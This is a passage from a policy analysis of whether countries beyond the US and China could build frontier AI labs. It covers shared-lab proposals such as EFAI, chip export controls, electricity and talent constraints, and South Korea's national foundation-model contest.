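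Other motives are cheaper to satisfy. Gordon (2026), in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*, writes that Europeans mostly want to keep personal data at home, while governments in the Middle East and much of Asia want a local industry. A state that mainly wants good AI in its own language can get it without a leading lab of its own. Votee AI, a Hong Kong company, trained a Cantonese model for around $250,000, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, got its Arabic model from the Chinese lab MiniMax.

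Bargaining power probably doesn't require a leading lab either. A buyer with a usable alternative, even a somewhat worse one, can push for better terms, and Leicht accepts that Chinese open-weight models already weaken the American companies' position a little. Only the military argument and the fear of being cut off for a long time are clear reasons to have a leading lab.

### One state, one lab

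States have already paid for some of the largest training runs outside the United States and China, including Falcon 180B, Metabrain, LLM-jp-3 and Apertus. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia no longer pass either compute test, though, and Japan is about to drop out. Their governments and state bodies were willing to pay for one big run, but a leading lab needs a much bigger one every year or two. South Korea is trying to build up its companies with a government-sponsored contest for the best homegrown model.

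Leicht thinks no middle power could reach the frontier alone. He argues that their capital markets are too shallow, their treasuries are too small, and the United States could put pressure on them through trade or defence. He proposes that several countries share a lab.

### Proposals for a shared lab

In October 2025 Taylor and Tan's *Public AI is the new multilateralism* proposed an "Airbus for AI", named after the aircraft maker that European governments set up to compete with Boeing. Middle powers would create a public-private lab to train a family of base models and give them away. Public AI (2025), which is developing the idea, describes it as a multilateral lab "for the rest of the world".

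A month later, the Paris Peace Forum published *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), co-written by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The paper estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. It argues that a group of "AI bridge powers" could still build competitive models by pooling computing, researchers and data, but that keeping up afterwards would probably take significantly more investment.

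Leicht's June 2026 plan includes a full budget. He estimates the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years, but warns that his figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

| Item | Cost over four years ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to limit political opposition, such as energy subsidies | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing companies and teams | 25 |
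| Rented chips and converted supercomputers for the first months | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 |

The money would buy about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, or some 7.5 million H100-equivalents by the conversion used for Mistral's chips. That is more than all five leading American labs were using at the end of 2025.

The EU, Canada and Australia would be the first members. Leicht would invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts they would reliably join because they depend on American security guarantees. Researchers would run the lab like a private company. Each government would appoint a senior "project czar" to deal with the lab. It would also hold shares that it couldn't cash in early, which would make leaving costly. If things went well, the lab might release a frontier model within about two years.

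Leicht doesn't expect any of his plan to happen. He wrote it partly to show how far existing European efforts are from what competing at the frontier would require.

### What governments have committed

The first shared lab with government backing is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which will be a non-profit. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, while governments provide computing time. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the lab has over €1 billion in initial funding and will start work in the second quarter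 of 2027. Leicht's budget is about 400 times as large as EFAI's.

Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written news summary, puts EFAI's computing time at 100 million chip-hours a year. If that is right, EFAI will have the equivalent of about 11,400 chips running non-stop. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $200 million a year, compared with the roughly $50 billion OpenAI committed to computing for 2026.

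Even so, EFAI could pass a compute test. If its chips matched the H100, a year's allowance would be about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the utilisation assumed for Grok 4. At today's public cut-offs, it would need 4 per cent of that allowance to pass the hundredfold test and 40 per cent to pass the tenfold test. But if the largest run has grown fivefold a year since Grok 4 and continues to, the hundredfold cut-off will reach about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2027, roughly twice EFAI's whole allowance, though newer chips would narrow the gap.

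EFAI may never attempt such a run, because its purpose is to study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world. A breakthrough there could make the leaders' larger budgets matter less. Leicht thinks such attempts are worth making but unlikely to succeed, since a lab with far more computing power would probably find the new method first.

European announcements also tend to exceed the money committed. When the EU opened a €30 billion call for large AI data centres in July, only about €1 billion was committed (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*). Canada has an AI alliance with Germany, but neither Canada nor Australia is among EFAI's founders.

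### CERN, Airbus and ITER

European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954, and it reached the front of its field. Its Large Hadron Collider is the most powerful particle accelerator in the world, and physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a proposal for an international AI lab, gives CERN's budget as $1.2 billion a year, about an eighth of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. CERN's physicists could also plan a machine over decades without a competitor overtaking them every few weeks.

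Airbus is a closer match because it had to beat commercial rivals. France and West Germany formed the consortium in 1970, and its first airliner entered service in 1974. The A320, the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire controls, followed in 1988, and Airbus delivered more aircraft than Boeing for the first time in 2003. The United States has estimated that European governments gave Airbus about $18 billion in subsidised financing over nearly four decades. If EFAI starts in 2027 and takes as long as Airbus took to reach the A320, it will reach a comparable stage in 2045. But Airbus could win orders with a good aircraft that arrived late because airlines fly the same design for decades, whereas an AI model that arrives two years late is usually obsolete.

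ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, shows how a jointly funded project can run late and over budget. Seven partners, including the EU, the United States and China, signed the agreement in 2006 and hoped to switch the machine on in 2016. They now plan to start research in 2034, and the cost has risen from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion. Splitting the manufacture of parts among the partners contributed to the delays. A shared AI lab could avoid some of these problems by buying standard chips, but each member would still demand a share of the work.

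### Which country would host it

ITER's partners were deadlocked for about eighteen months over whether to build in France or Japan. Japan gave way in return for a fifth of the staff posts and the right to nominate the first director-general. Leicht expects similar bargaining over an AI lab, and would spread its staff over several cities and its data centres over several countries.

If a forecast assigns each lab to the country of its headquarters, a successful EFAI based in Germany would give Germany a leading lab and Poland none, even though both had backed it. Canada or Australia could likewise pay billions into a shared lab and still not count as having one under the 2023 questions. Assigning labs by ownership would be fairer to the member countries, but a single lab could then change the answer to yes for several of them.

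### The case against building

Many policy researchers think most states should spend their money on something other than a lab. Samira Gazzane's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (World Economic Forum, 2026) notes that over 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, but only a handful have backed it with money for their own computing. It argues that the most successful countries choose, layer by layer, what to build at home and what to get from trusted partners.

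In *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, Belli (2026) counts eight such layers, from data and energy to education and cybersecurity, and considers self-sufficiency in all of them impossible for most countries. He wants states to be able to understand, develop and regulate AI systems. A country could do much of this with adapted open-weight models and its own data centres.

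The economic argument is that using AI matters as much as making it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* cites a Microsoft report in which the United Arab Emirates and Singapore ranked near the top in the share of people using generative AI in late 2025, while the United States ranked 24th. The Microsoft report measures how many people use AI, not how much they gain from it, but it shows that a country can adopt AI quickly without a leading lab.

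Chatham House describes another option, in which a country commits fully to American or Chinese AI in exchange for guaranteed access and lower costs. The American order in June counts against this option because it made no exception for allies. But access returned within three weeks, and building a lab takes years.

Leicht himself makes a good argument against the cheaper kind of national lab, one that stays a few months behind the leaders. If the United States restricts access to its best models, such a lab won't be good enough, and it will have no released model to copy. If access stays open, the country can buy something better. The argument leaves out intermediate cases, such as a cut-off that lasts a year or a supplier that raises its prices sharply. The lab would be useful then, although a Chinese open-weight model might do the same job for free, at least for users who trust it.

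### Whether the money would last

Leicht's $125 billion a year is about 0.6 per cent of the EU's economic output, so Europe could afford it. European governments spent hundreds of billions during the pandemic and the 2022 energy crisis, but voters could feel those emergencies, and most of the spending ended within a few years. CERN has had steady funding for seven decades, but its yearly budget is only about a hundredth of Leicht's figure.

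Passing the capability test requires less than Leicht wants to buy, because he aims to match the leaders. The top Chinese technology companies invested $63 billion in 2025, which supported several labs that pass the test as well as the companies' other businesses. One lab might therefore need only a small fraction of $125 billion a year to pass, though still far more than EFAI has.

Rising costs are the harder problem. Even if costs grow only 1.7-fold a year, the slowest rate considered earlier, a lab's budget has to increase fourteenfold in five years. Governments rarely increase spending that fast on anything outside a war. If the leading labs' spending levels off around 2030, a fixed public budget will go much further, and a government that has funded a modest lab until then will have a team ready to expand.

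So far governments have responded to June's cut-off with one lab, which costs about as much per year as a mid-sized university. A longer cut-off, or one aimed at allies, could persuade them to do more, and Leicht expects that more countries might join a shared lab after one or two more cut-offs.

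## Whether a third country can secure chips, electricity and researchers

EFAI's backers have found enough computing time for a modest lab. A lab that passed the capability test year after year would need far more chips, the electricity to run them and people who had trained large models before. People who expect the United States and China to remain the only leaders think newcomers will run short of these resources. Those who expect catching up to be cheap think a newcomer will need less of them, and those who expect governments to step in think public money can buy them.

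One training run needs fewer chips and less power than headlines suggest. The table shows the cluster that could finish a run in five and a half months at the utilisation assumed for Grok 4. The power figures come from OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas. *The Compute Coalition*, a June 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper on the economics of data centres, reports that the site was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts in December 2025.

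| Size of run | On public figures | If the largest run has grown fivefold a year since Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes hundredfold test | 1,000 H100-equivalents, 1 MW | 10,000 H100-equivalents, 8 MW |
| Passes tenfold test | 10,000 H100-equivalents, 8 MW | 100,000 H100-equivalents, 80 MW |
| Matches the largest | 100,000 H100-equivalents, 80 MW | 1 million H100-equivalents, 800 MW |

A lab also needs chips for experiments and for its users, so its whole fleet must be several times larger than what it uses for training. Even so, 100,000 H100-equivalents is less than half a per cent of what Nvidia will ship in 2026. The world makes enough chips for another lab, but it is harder to say who will let the lab have them.

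### Making a leading AI chip

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which keeps them supplied with data. Memory makers build HBM by stacking ordinary memory dies. A packaging plant then mounts the logic and the memory side by side on an interposer, a base with thousands of very fine wires. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two logic dies to eight stacks of memory.

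| Step | Leading companies | Chinese alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google with Broadcom (US) | Huawei |
| Advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | None before about 2030 |
| Making the logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC, at half the transistor density |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT, two generations behind |
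| Packaging | TSMC and others in Taiwan | Domestic plants |

According to Epoch AI, ASML makes almost all advanced lithography machines. TSMC makes chips designed by competing American companies. No country, including the United States, can do every step of chipmaking at the leading level.

Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands each have something the Americans need, which should help them in a negotiation. But making lithography machines, for example, doesn't by itself enable a country to train a model. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. It finds that national policies tend to name familiar end products, such as language models, and omit the materials, packaging and networking hardware behind them.

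### Where the chips are and who controls them

Epoch AI estimates from customs records and Chinese production data that 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips, so most of them appear in customs records. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data, adds that the American share rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

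That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries combined. The world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so these countries would have had some 3.6 million, about twice what OpenAI was using. The figure is rough because it combines two datasets. Still, it would be plenty for several labs if the chips were all in one place and the host countries controlled them.

Countries that host data centres mostly don't control the chips inside them. The five American hyperscalers own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and they build data centres abroad as well as at home. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* therefore treats ownership and location as separate questions. It also treats use separately, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips. A government can tax and regulate a data centre on its soil, but it usually can't make the owner cancel a contract with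 OpenAI and give the chips to a local start-up. It could seize the chips, but Nvidia would be unlikely to sell it replacements, which it would soon need because AI chips age fast.

Liu and Turobov give Switzerland and Vietnam as two extreme cases. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four activities, and Vietnamese companies hold one position. Liu and Turobov point out that neither having companies in the supply chain nor hosting activities gives a government control by itself.

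Countries that lack their own chips or electricity usually rent computing from abroad. The World Bank calls computing "highly tradable across borders" and estimates that the United States accounts for 87 per cent of the world's cloud computing exports. Abu Dhabi did a large training run on rented computing for its Falcon 180B model. But a lab that rents from American companies needs the consent of both those companies and the US government.

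### American export rules in December 2026

The United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China since October 2022. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Framework, including its controls on AI model weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The framework was a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration had already dropped.

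Companies from Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, Britain and the larger EU countries, all American allies, can buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence, and so can companies from Taiwan and India. The United States no longer plans to set national quotas.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on remote access requires a licence for chips sent anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre receiving them will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on shipments by renting the same chips in third countries, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

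"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is only about 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. A company just below that threshold could reach the public hundredfold cut-off in a little over seven months, but would need about six years if the largest run is really ten times the size of Grok 4's.

Some neutral states lost more. The rule adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that chips sent there will go on to China. It also restores older requirements for many countries, including the Gulf states. In the five newly added countries, however, companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Microsoft can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can, so the rule makes it easier for these countries to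 host chips than to control them.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites a Korean newspaper report that Nvidia asked the manufacturers it works with to stop sending AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told buyers in those countries that they won't fill existing orders, and banks have put related loans on hold. A lab in Jakarta that planned in October to open a cluster in the spring would now have to start again.

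Sanctioned states are much worse off. Russia can't legally buy the chips, and the new rule limits what its companies can rent elsewhere. China gets a little more. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed the policy on Nvidia's H200, an older but still useful chip, from presuming denial to judging each application on its merits. This time Beijing held back. Some 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because China had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report that Crawford (2026) relays in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*

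The main problem for an ally is that US chip export policy may not last. The US government has changed who may buy chips several times in four years, and a data centre takes two years or more to build. After the June order on Fable and Mythos, a similar order on chips is at least conceivable.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that, despite export controls, smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure excludes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites another estimate of over 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025.

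Some of the evidence that chips are smuggled to China comes from mismatched trade records. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such mismatches often have innocent causes. Price is a better clue. Nanos and colleagues report that servers on the Malaysian and Indonesian routes cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and argue that only AI servers cost that much. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) describes other channels, including purchases by universities and a corporate network behind an importer of $4.6 billion in chips.

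A country like Russia could use the same methods on a smaller scale. It would need perhaps 10,000 H100-equivalents to meet the hundredfold test, or 1.5 per cent of the number Epoch AI estimates reached China. Smuggling enough for a lab like OpenAI would be far harder, because a cluster of that size shows up in satellite images and needs a steady supply of spare parts. China's huge market also makes the trade worthwhile for middlemen. For other countries, the main effect of smuggling so far has been that honest buyers in Malaysia and Singapore must apply for licences.

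### Whether Huawei could supply others

Huawei is the only serious alternative for a country that can't buy American chips or doesn't want to depend on them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to ship 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the most favourable extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

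Memory is the immediate problem. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips use Chinese-made HBM. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory, which suits some of the work of answering users but is a disadvantage for other tasks. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1 per cent of Nvidia's output that year.

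The chips are weaker too. Huawei's latest has half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) forecasts that Huawei will stay about four years behind until 2030. Huawei tries to make up for this by wiring thousands of chips together, but training models on them is still difficult. DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on Huawei's chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

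China currently has few AI chips to spare for export. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have placed large orders and that Chinese factories can barely keep up. Wccftech cites a more optimistic forecast from the investment firm Bernstein, in which China eventually makes more AI chips than it needs and exports the rest. That depends on solving the memory problem, which looks unlikely before 2030 based on Epoch AI's figures.

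Huawei could still supply a friendly government with enough chips for a small cluster. Matching 10,000 H100s would take about 17,000 average Huawei chips, or roughly 1 per cent of the company's output this year. Matching the 600,000 H100-equivalents that SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025 would take two thirds of that output, and Beijing would be unlikely to agree while Chinese labs are short of chips.

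### How access to chips could change by 2045

The forecasts for Huawei stop around 2030, and its output could change a great deal in the fifteen years from then to 2045. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is only 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia may make in 2028, but it is close to the whole world's stock at the end of 2025. If China also builds its own advanced lithography machines in the 2030s, a third country could use the competition between two suppliers to get better terms. Depending on Washington or Beijing would be a small improvement on depending on Washington alone.

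A war over Taiwan would leave few new chips for anyone, and the countries that already had large clusters would keep their lead for years. American export controls could also get tighter if chips start transmitting their location, which Tavenner says policymakers increasingly favor as a way to catch smugglers.

The best sign of real change would be a good model trained by a lab outside the United States and China, on chips that neither government could withhold. A more modest sign would be a long-term American guarantee to supply allies with chips, if it stayed in force after a change of president. More data centres in Paris or Abu Dhabi would be a much weaker sign, unless local labs had priority in using the chips.

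### Connecting enough electricity

A run large enough for the hundredfold test needs a few megawatts, which any of these countries can supply. A whole leading lab needs far more. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which would use about 17 terawatt-hours a year if it ran continuously, or around 5 per cent of Britain's electricity consumption and more than a fifth of Israel's.

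Large countries can generate that much electricity, but not all of them can connect it quickly. The Carnegie Endowment estimated how long a 100-megawatt AI data centre takes to start running once it has its permits and a plan for power.

| Country | Months to first operation |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

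The other five countries in the comparison are Australia, Canada, Finland, France and India. In most of the ten, a data centre takes two to three years to build. These figures are rough medians from finished and announced projects, and they exclude early planning and the year or so it takes to reach full capacity. Individual sites vary widely. OpenAI switched on the first 147 megawatts at Abilene in thirteen months, while the American company Colt took six years from buying the land to opening a smaller data centre in Mumbai.

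Delay matters more than the price of electricity. In the Carnegie model, opening a year late costs an American data centre $543 million over its life, while doubling its electricity bill costs $441 million. This is because chips and other computing equipment make up most of the investment and cost about the same everywhere. A country with expensive electricity can therefore still attract data centres if it connects them to the grid quickly, and cheap hydropower does little to attract them if they have to wait a long time for a connection.

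Slow grid connections also put a country further behind its competitors. The record for computing capacity at one site has been doubling every seven months. If Germany and the United States approved equally large sites on the same day, the German one would open eighteen months after the American one, and at that rate the record would rise almost sixfold in between.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), who wrote the Carnegie paper with Teddy Tawil, think Europe's major known AI data centres combined have less computing power than one site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. They found no large working cluster in Australia, Italy or South Korea. France and Australia plan gigawatt sites, but these will at best match what the leaders built years earlier. The UAE ranks first on overall returns, followed by the United States, then Finland, Canada and India, with Germany last. A delay of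 a year and a half, which war in the Gulf could cause, would drop the UAE to fourth.

The American lead in electricity isn't secure either. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, notes that American projects wait years for grid connections. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth in the Carnegie ranking. American companies would probably respond by building more abroad, so other countries would host more chips but wouldn't gain a lab.

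Of the three inputs, electricity is the easiest to fix by 2045. Even Germany's 42-month wait is less than a fifth of the time remaining, and a lab can train in another country while it waits. Governments can also shorten the queues without relying on Washington or TSMC. The gigawatt sites already running, and how long they took to connect, are better evidence of whether governments have done so than announcements are, because developers often announce far more than they build.

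### Where the researchers are

The most useful public count of top researchers is getting old. The think tank MacroPolo counted researchers with papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and treated them as roughly the top fifth of the field. In 2019, 59 per cent of them worked in the United States and 11 per cent in China. By 2022, the American share had fallen to 42 per cent and the Chinese share had risen to 28 per cent.

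The United States and China together had 70 per cent of the world's best researchers in both years. China's share rose by as much as the United States' share fell, so the share of all other countries combined stayed at 30 per cent. That is well above their share of computing power. If talent were the main obstacle, one would expect more leading labs among them.

Many of America's AI researchers come from abroad, so a change in migration could matter a lot. Stanford HAI's AI Index finds that 89 per cent fewer AI researchers now move to the United States each year than in 2017. That figure counts only new arrivals, and American labs could rely on their existing staff for a long time. It also doesn't show where the others went. Some probably stayed in China, whose own labs have become much more attractive. In MacroPolo's data, even India kept about a fifth of its top researchers in 2022, after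 losing nearly all of them in 2019.

A conference paper is also weak evidence that someone can help run a leading lab. Training a large model involves keeping tens of thousands of chips running for months and deciding which results from small experiments will hold up at a larger scale. People mostly learn this by doing it, and few places outside the American and Chinese labs have enough chips for that. A shortage of chips therefore leads to a shortage of experienced people a few years later.

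A lab needs only a few dozen experienced senior researchers, who can train others, as Mistral's quick start suggests. Governments can pay for such a team more easily than for its chips. In Leicht's $500 billion plan for a shared lab, staff account for 13 per cent of the cost. But good researchers want to work where the computing power is, and a high salary only partly makes up for a lack of it.

By 2045 AI may do much of this work. That could help a newcomer that lacks experienced staff, provided it can buy access to a model good enough to replace them. It would also make computing power matter even more, and the leading labs have most of it. Until then, a few dozen senior people leaving the American labs to start companies in their home country would be a better sign of its chances than thousands of new graduates.

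### When American companies buy strong labs

Some countries have had excellent labs and lost control of them. Google bought London's DeepMind in 2014, ServiceNow bought Montreal's Element AI in 2020, and AMD bought Finland's Silo AI in 2024. A lab outside the United States could also lose its team without being sold, as the American lab Inflection did in 2024 when Microsoft hired most of its staff and paid to license its models.

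Sales of AI labs to American technology companies make sense for both sides. A successful lab soon needs more chips than its investors can pay for, and the American companies have both the chips and the money. The lab's founders can sell, or spend the next few years raising money to rent chips from the same companies. No good count exists of how many strong labs have been sold, so it is hard to tell whether a sale is the usual outcome or only the one people remember.

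Sales of labs also affect which countries will count as hosts in 2045. If each lab is counted under its owner's country, a sale to a foreign company takes it off the host country's count, even if the host trained the researchers and the lab was founded there and is still based there, as with DeepMind in Britain.

Governments can block the sale of an AI lab. Britain has had broad powers to do so since January 2022, under a law that covers AI companies. But a veto doesn't give the lab what it hoped to get from the buyer. In 2013 the French government stopped Yahoo from taking over the video site Dailymotion, which never caught up with its competitor YouTube. A government that wants to keep its best lab probably has to offer it chips or large contracts as well. Mistral has stayed independent and in Paris, but that hasn't been enough to keep it close to the leading labs.

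## South Korea, Japan and Taiwan

South Korea, Japan and Taiwan each supply something the leading labs need. South Korean companies make most of the memory for AI chips, Taiwan makes the chips, and Japan's SoftBank has put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI. Of the three, only South Korea is clearly trying to build its own frontier model.

### South Korea's contest for a national model

In June 2025 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT opened a contest to build a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that companies and public bodies can adapt. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes the goal as a model that Koreans could train, change and run without depending on a foreign lab. Fifteen groups applied, and the ministry chose the five led by LG AI Research, the mobile operator SK Telecom, the search company Naver's cloud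 business, the games company NCSoft's NC AI and the start-up Upstage. The ministry planned to judge their models about every six months, dropping the weakest team each time and giving its resources to the others, until two were left.

For the first round, the government rented about 3,000 H100-equivalents from SK Telecom and Naver for the other three teams to use. It spent about $45 million on data, including Korean books, news articles and broadcasts. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted. The contest's total budget is about $350 million, less than 1 per cent of what OpenAI committed to computing for 2026.

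South Korea's national AI model project aimed for at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best models, as Nam (2026) reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. On the ECI, 95 per cent of Claude Fable 5's score is about 154, which is seven months behind the frontier at the recent rate of progress. This target is stricter than the capability test, and China's Z.ai would have missed it in September.

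In each round, benchmarks counted for 40 per cent of the marks, expert assessments for 35 and user ratings for 25. NC AI came last in January 2026. The ministry also disqualified Naver because its entry used vision and audio components from Alibaba's Qwen models. Naver said it could replace them with its own at any time, and the rules had been unclear until after the teams submitted their models. The decision removed one of three entrants that had trained language models before ChatGPT came out. Naver Cloud has since won a separate state contract for a cybersecurity model, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026).

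That left the ministry one team short, so it held an extra selection and let in Motif Technologies, a start-up founded in February 2025.

### The start-up that scored highest and lost

In the second round, Motif's model, Motif 3, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31. The ministry eliminated Motif on 18 August. The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that Motif had outstanding technology but did less well on usability (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

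Motif complained that the scoring formula had shrunk its 16-point lead over LG on the index to about four points (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). Kan and colleagues add that users knew whose model they were testing, and that the experts graded criteria such as "future plans" and "ecosystem impact", which favour big companies. These criticisms are fair, but open-weight models often do better on benchmarks than in everyday work, which may partly explain the low marks from users.

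Motif has fewer than 30 staff, and had raised only $17 million and had 768 Nvidia B200 chips. Kan and colleagues estimate that the computing for Motif 3 cost about $15 million, including experiments, and call it the best open-weight model from outside China. It beat Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Thinking Machines' Inkling on the index. This is better evidence than any of Mistral's recent work that a third country can catch up cheaply.

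Motif 3 may even have passed the capability test for a while. To be within twelve months of the front in July 2026, a model needed an ECI of at least 147, which Grok 4 had scored a year earlier. Epoch AI's September data have no ECI for Motif 3, but Nemotron 3 Ultra has 143.1. If Motif 3's lead over Nemotron on the Intelligence Index carries over to the ECI, its score could have been above or below 147. The lead might also be smaller on the ECI, since the Intelligence Index favours skills that are easy to train for.

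Motif 3 almost certainly fails the hundredfold compute test, though. It uses only 13 billion of its 314 billion parameters for each token, according to Money Today (2026). To reach today's public cut-off, it would have needed about 64 trillion training tokens, more than four times as many as DeepSeek-V3 had. By contrast, Falcon 180B passed both compute tests despite being a mediocre model. Upstage's entry, Solar Open2, uses 15 billion parameters per token and would have needed about 56 trillion tokens. SK Telecom's A.X K2 is a likelier candidate. It has 688 billion parameters in total, according to *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것* (안 and 서, 2026). Unless A.X K2 or LG's new model qualifies, South Korea will stop passing the hundredfold test this month.

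### A second, larger programme

By then the government had started to doubt its contest. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had come out in April, and ministers concluded that giving several rivals about a thousand chips each would never produce anything comparable. The remaining teams told the ministry the same when it asked them. In October it announced a separate frontier project with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state money, ten times the contest's budget. According to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026), the state will buy shares instead of paying subsidies, and private investors must match its money. About 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, and the rest is for data. The chip budget comes to $290,000 per chip, so it presumably covers servers and networking as well.

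The project is due to start in March 2027, a month after the ministry picks the contest's two finalists, and is meant to compete with the best Chinese open-weight models. Single companies, consortia and special-purpose companies can all apply, according to 凤凰网's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026), so Motif could return as an applicant. Kan and colleagues had warned in September that Motif might have to leave the country to find money and chips.

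A Vera Rubin chip is about four times as fast as an H100 on 16-bit arithmetic and nearly nine times as fast on 8-bit, so 10,000 of them equal 40,000 to 90,000 H100s. At the utilisation assumed for Grok 4, they could complete a training run of 2 to 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in five and a half months. That is at least four times today's public cut-off for the tenfold test. But if the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year, the Korean run would be close to the true hundredfold cut-off at the end of 2027 and far below the tenfold one.

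Korean academics have other doubts. In Lee's *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026), Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that the contest was originally also meant to produce a frontier model, and that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". He wants the government to state its goal and timeline. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies to drop the contest's models as soon as a better Korean one exists, and questions why the state should keep paying for both.

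Funding in 2028 is a bigger worry, because the 4.7 trillion won would pay for one cluster and a leading lab needs a larger one every year or two. Customers could help pay for later clusters, and the government is trying to create demand. It has chosen SK Telecom, KT and Kakao to offer every Korean a free AI service, and the ministry's budget plan set aside 250 billion won (about $190 million) for it in 2027. That is enough for ten million users a day, according to *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026). The money would be a useful start for a small lab, but OpenAI earns that much in a couple of days.

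### What the memory makers are worth to a Korean lab

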